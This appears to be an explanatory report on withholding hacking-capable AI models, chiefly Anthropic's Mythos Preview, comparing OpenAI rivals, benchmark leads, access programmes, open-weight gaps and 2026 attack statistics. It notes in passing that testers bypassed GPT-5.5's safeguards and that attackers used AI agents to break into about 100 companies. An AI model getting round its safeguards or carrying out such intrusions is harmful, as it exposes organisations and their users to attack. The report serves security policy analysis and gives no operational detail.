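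The companies have changed places on access for individuals. All three of Anthropic's levels include its strongest Mythos models with adjusted safeguards, so an individual can now get Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their usual safeguards for Blue users, and individuals cannot apply for Red, though they can still get reduced refusals on some slightly older models. It is unclear which offer is more useful in practice, because neither company has published refusal rates that would allow a comparison.

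OpenAI probably still has the larger programme. In September it reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, though one company may have several workspaces. Anthropic's last comparable figure, from June, was about 200 organisations in Glasswing. It has since opened its Mythos models to applicants.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, to selected Red customers in November. The model's early users include Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla, which had done some of the best-known work with Mythos Preview, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber* lists the price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

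New applicants can no longer get access to either of the spring's models. Anthropic's three levels begin with later versions of Mythos, and OpenAI has closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new customers. On 1 February 2027, OpenAI will also remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

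## Did a rival of similar strength weaken the case for restricting Mythos Preview?

OpenAI caught up sooner than Anthropic had predicted, so defenders had less time to prepare than Anthropic's argument assumed. That weakened the case for restricting Mythos Preview but did not refute it, because GPT-5.5's public version refused many security requests. Its release therefore did not give attackers access to all the capabilities that AISI had measured.

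### Anthropic's argument

The argument in Anthropic's launch announcement depends on four claims:

- Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious flaws in software that banks, hospitals and power grids rely on.
- Other developers will need time to build a model as good.
- Until they do, withholding Mythos Preview keeps that level of skill away from attackers.
- Defenders can use the time to find and patch the most important flaws.

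Anthropic wrote only that it would "not be long" before such skills spread. Logan Graham, who leads the company's frontier red team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave a more specific estimate. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Graham estimated that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Graham meant this as a warning, adding that the security industry "needs to understand that these capabilities may come soon". By May, Axios was describing the same estimate as a head start that defenders had been promised and were losing.

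Even the six months Graham estimated were open to doubt on the day of the announcement. The article that reported the estimate also quoted a source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Sam Altman said OpenAI was seeing "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

### How long did the lead last?

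OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI published near-equal scores for the two a week later. But those scores were for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Other measures give a longer lead:

| Measure | First OpenAI model to come within a point of Mythos Preview, or pass it | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert hacking tasks, early checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | 16 |
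| CyberGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 76 |
| The Last Ones, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 |

The 76-day lead on CyberGym overstates Mythos Preview's advantage, because GPT-5.5 was little more than a point behind in April. The 93-day lead on the other two tests is more meaningful, because GPT-5.5 was well behind on both.

All of these leads are shorter than six months, so Graham's estimate was too long on every measure in the table. It was still reasonable, because on Epoch AI's index a model that followed the earlier trend would have taken about seven months to reach Mythos Preview's level. OpenAI got there faster because its models were also ahead of the trend.

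The difference between two weeks and three months matters a great deal to defenders. If Anthropic's partners fixed serious flaws at a steady rate, they would fix about half as many in three months as in six months, but only about an eleventh as many in 16 days. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so some had longer than these dates suggest.

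### Was the restriction hype?

Anthropic was the first major developer to judge a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The article found security experts divided over how big an advance Mythos was.

Some critics thought the danger was mainly a selling point. Altman complained of "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. But Altman ran OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which limited its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders in May.

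Bruce Schneier, who had less of a stake in the matter, called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) and wrote that many reporters had repeated the company's claims uncritically. A month later, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, he proposed a more specific motive: Mythos was very expensive to run and Anthropic did not appear to have the resources for a general release, so refusing one "makes a virtue out of necessity". He added that hinting at capabilities that outsiders could not check might also raise the company's valuation.

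A shortage of computing power could well have influenced the timing. It does not explain why Anthropic selected its customers, since a company short of capacity could have sold the model to anyone who would pay enough. According to Graham, Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It first gave the model to an even smaller group, whose feedback was "overwhelmingly clear", and then decided on the limited launch.

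A company can have selfish reasons for a sensible decision. Schneier took the danger seriously. Both posts warn that models from several developers were becoming very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and the May essay adds that "the truth is scary". He objected to treating this as a story about one company's model.

Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June and concluded that the Mythos models' abilities were not just hype. It expected that if the models became widely available, developers would have to patch flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

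### Skill that comes with general progress

After GPT-5.5, a second company's model, reached a similar level within weeks, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was probably not "a breakthrough specific to one model". Hacking skill seemed to be a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, AISI warned, further increases could follow quickly, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

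This explanation was close to Anthropic's own, since the company had not set out to teach Mythos Preview hacking. But it gives reason to doubt a forecast of a long lead. If hacking skill comes with general ability, any developer with an equally capable general model will probably find that it is equally good at hacking, whether or not the developer intended that. OpenAI's models were already close to Anthropic's in general ability.

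It also means that a developer cannot easily avoid the problem by leaving hacking out of a model's training. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly told Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, that work on coding had produced a "dramatic increase" in models' ability to do security tasks such as analysing large amounts of code.

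If the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) reading is right, withholding one model can only delay the spread of the skill. Because the delay is short, it is less valuable, and preparation is more urgent. AISI wrote in May that access to "today's controlled capabilities may diffuse over time" and that there was a critical window to build resilience. Graham also stressed preparation, and told The Decoder in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, "Within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb (relative to other new models)." He expected that other companies might release models of similar ability openly or without safeguards.

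In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, praised Anthropic's restraint but doubted that competitors such as OpenAI and xAI would show the same. He argued that releases needed government oversight, without which the public was at the mercy of individual chief executives.

The American government's involvement was uneven. OpenAI met far less political resistance when it released its stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber in June than Anthropic had over Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios wrote that this raised questions about what had triggered the administration's concerns. If the reason was hacking ability, the government should have treated similar models alike.

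### Equal skill is not equal access

Like Schneier, some writers emphasised that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that it was comparable to Mythos but "generally available right now". The Decoder went further, suggesting that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution.

These comparisons combine a model's underlying skill, which is what it can do when nothing blocks it, with its accessible skill, which is what a particular user can get it to do. Government testers usually want to measure underlying skill, so they try to remove the obstacles. For instance, CAISI and AISI switched off safeguards that stay on in the public versions of American models.

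The difference was large for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's React example, for instance, the public version refused. Most people with a ChatGPT account therefore could not simply ask GPT-5.5 to repeat the attack it had carried out for AISI.

AISI's testers found that people could bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards, and could not verify whether OpenAI's later updates had solved the problem. A determined attacker might therefore have been able to use more of GPT-5.5's capabilities than an ordinary user. But OpenAI could still watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its filters, none of which is possible with a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

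Anthropic's third claim is about accessible skill. Once GPT-5.5 was public, withholding Mythos Preview protected people only from what attackers could do with it but not with GPT-5.5 or another model they already had access to. That protection could still have been large, because Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits for well-defended software and GPT-5.5 came with filters. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview with filters too, but it did not think any developer had good enough ones.

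Open-weight models are a better guide to how long restricting Mythos Preview would offer protection, because users can remove the safeguards from those models. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and called this gap a "preparation time" for defenders. Counting from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might not repeat the unusually large jumps of that spring.

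Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, with its weights due later. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the government testers' exploit tasks. It completed The Last Ones once, but on ExploitBench it never got its own code to run by exploiting any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20. Mythos Preview's lead in exploit writing over models that anyone could run without supervision had therefore lasted more than three months. Graham's estimate would have held up better if it had been about those models.

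### Could defenders use the time?

Finding a flaw only helps defenders if people install the repair. In April, Schneier wrote that finding a flaw to fix it was easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it, but in May he wrote that finding and exploiting seemed easier. Both claims can be true, because a model may quickly suggest a repair that never reaches an old router or a neglected server. Schneier pointed out that many systems can't be patched and that many others don't get patched.

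Attackers can also learn from a patch where a flaw was. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported that an AI agent had found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In its annual report, Microsoft expected known but unpatched flaws to pile up for several years.

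A large batch of newly published flaws may therefore put organisations that are slow to install patches in more danger for a while. Schneier expected a more dangerous short term but thought defenders would eventually gain the advantage as models learned to write more secure software.

### Did attacks increase after GPT-5.5's release?

Attacks increased in 2026, but there is little evidence that GPT-5.5 was the cause. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited between January and August, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. The monthly rate for flaws that GTIG rated high risk quadrupled, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months. GTIG's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation.

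Much of the increase in exploitation may reflect the larger number of known flaws. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, and that exploitation grew by almost 100%. Attackers were therefore exploiting about the same share of known flaws. Defenders added to the number of known flaws through their own searches with AI, including those under Project Glasswing.

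Attacks on zero-days rose less, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. GTIG suggested that most of the growth came from N-days, which are already public, and that attackers might be using AI to study patches and write exploits quickly. Many coding models can help with this work, so the figures are not evidence that GPT-5.5 in particular drove the increase.

Where investigators have described the models used in attacks, the evidence points to models other than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber. From 25 September, a hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker used DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code and spent about $5,000, or $50 per company. In November, Google described what it considered the first observed attack in which an AI system found and exploited flaws without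 human help. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the system ran on locally hosted models, so no company's filters could block it.

Google had already reported, on 11 May, the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. GPT-5.5 had been out for only 18 days by then, so the attacker more likely used an earlier model.

Sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, as Epoch AI noted in June. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, in which releasing a filtered model of that strength almost certainly leads to disaster within weeks.

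Six months without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence against a moderate risk. Suppose someone thought such a release was equally likely to carry a 0% or a 10% risk of catastrophe in its first six months. If none occurred, their confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

A quiet period also doesn't show that GPT-5.5 caused no harm. Victims may take months to discover a break-in, and they can rarely tell which model the attacker used. The patches from Project Glasswing may also have prevented attacks. GPT-5.5 was filtered and worse at writing exploits than Mythos Preview, so its record is poor evidence of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released without filters.
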